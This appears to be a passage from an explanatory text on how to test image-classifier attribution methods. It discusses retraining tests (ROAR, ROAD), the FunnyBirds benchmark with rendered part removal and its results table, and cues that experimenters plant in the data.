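This matters for occlusion methods because large squares and smoothed masks produce smooth maps whatever the network does. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a likely case. Under ROAR, a mask-based method and Grad-CAM, which computes coarse maps from a late layer, scored slightly better than the paper's own method. After smoothing, the paper's method scored about as well as the other two.

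Outlines can push the result in the opposite direction. If an attribution marks a bird precisely and the test paints that area grey, the bird's silhouette remains. An ordinary network may already react to the outline, as it did with masked sunglasses, and a retrained network can easily learn to recognize birds by their silhouettes. Its accuracy then stays high, so an excellent attribution scores poorly.

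Yao Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed ROAD, for "remove and debias", which changes the replacement values to reduce it. Smooth maps still tend to score better under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their test with it, blurring the maps improved their scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. Retraining tests can therefore show that a set of pixels holds information that the rest of the picture lacks, but a difference between two attribution methods may only reflect how smooth their maps are.

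### Birds with removable beaks

Computer graphics can remove an object from a picture without covering anything. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generate pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, they render the same scene again without it. The background or the bird's body appears where the beak was, with the correct light and no edges from a mask.

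A bird without a beak would still be unfamiliar input for a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed up to five parts at random from the birds in half of the training pictures. For these pictures, the network learned to give equal probability to every species that had all the remaining parts. If three species share the visible wings, feet and tail, each should get a third. The network thus learns to treat a missing beak as unknown rather than as a sign of a species without a beak, which rendering alone could not teach it.

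Hesse and colleagues take the drop in the class score after removing a part as that part's true importance. They compare these drops with the attribution inside each part using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. Two other checks use the parts that an attribution marks as important. The predicted class should stay the same when only these parts remain and change when they are removed.

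| Method and network | Rank correlation with the true drops | Class stays with only the marked parts | Class changes without the marked parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, VGG-16 | 0.46 | 73% | 70% |
| RISE, ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 75% | 74% |
| RISE, vision transformer | 0.58 | 71% | 70% |
| LIME, VGG-16 | Not defined | 88% | 90% |
| LIME, ResNet-50 | Not defined | 94% | 92% |
| LIME, vision transformer | Not defined | 96% | 96% |
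| Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | 0.34 | 92% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 94% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients, vision transformer | 0.30 | 86% | 85% |

LIME has no correlation score because Hesse and colleagues used it in a form that only marks pixels as important or unimportant. It was much more reliable than RISE at finding the parts that mattered. It also marked fewer irrelevant parts, so it didn't succeed by marking everything. RISE ranked the parts by importance better than integrated gradients did on two of the three networks, but on the ResNet its ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. Hesse and colleagues suspect that RISE's maps are too coarse for small parts such as eyes.

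The study's standard is much better than the deletion test for judging whether an attribution describes these networks, but "true importance" still means the effect of removing one part at a time. If a beak and a tail are each enough to identify the species, removing either one may change the output little, as with the model that returns the larger of two inputs. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

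The results also don't show which replacement is right. RISE and LIME differ in how they divide the picture and combine the results, so the table can't isolate the effect of the replacement each one uses. Hesse and colleagues report no comparison between a rendered removal and a grey patch, a blur or an infill over the same part.

Their pictures would allow that comparison. With $x_{\text{rendered}}$ for the scene drawn without the beak and $x_{\text{grey}}$ for the original picture with the beak painted grey, the evidence introduced by grey is

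$$f(x_{\text{grey}}) - f(x_{\text{rendered}})$$

If the class score is 6 for the complete bird, 4 for the rendered removal and 3 for the grey patch, occlusion measures a drop of 3, of which 1 comes from the grey. Repeating the calculation with blur and with an infiller would show which replacement comes closest to the rendered removal. The answer would apply to networks that had learned what a missing beak means, but could differ for a network trained only on complete birds.

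### Cues that the experimenter plants

An experimenter can also build a known cue into the data. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, made the brightness of one corner indicate the digit in the picture. If the network's accuracy drops sharply without the corner, an attribution that gives the corner no importance is wrong.

Such a test can rule out a reference value. In those pictures the corner of a zero is black, so a black reference gives it a score of 0 and misses this cue in pictures of zeros. But any replacement that changes the corner's brightness could pass the test, including some that would add misleading evidence elsewhere.

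A planted cue is a more reliable test of where an attribution assigns credit than of how much it assigns, because the size of the cue's contribution still depends on the reference value.

An infiller that reveals one cue also won't necessarily reveal another. One that erases a bright corner from a black background could reveal that planted cue every time and still fail to reveal the husky classifier's reliance on snow.
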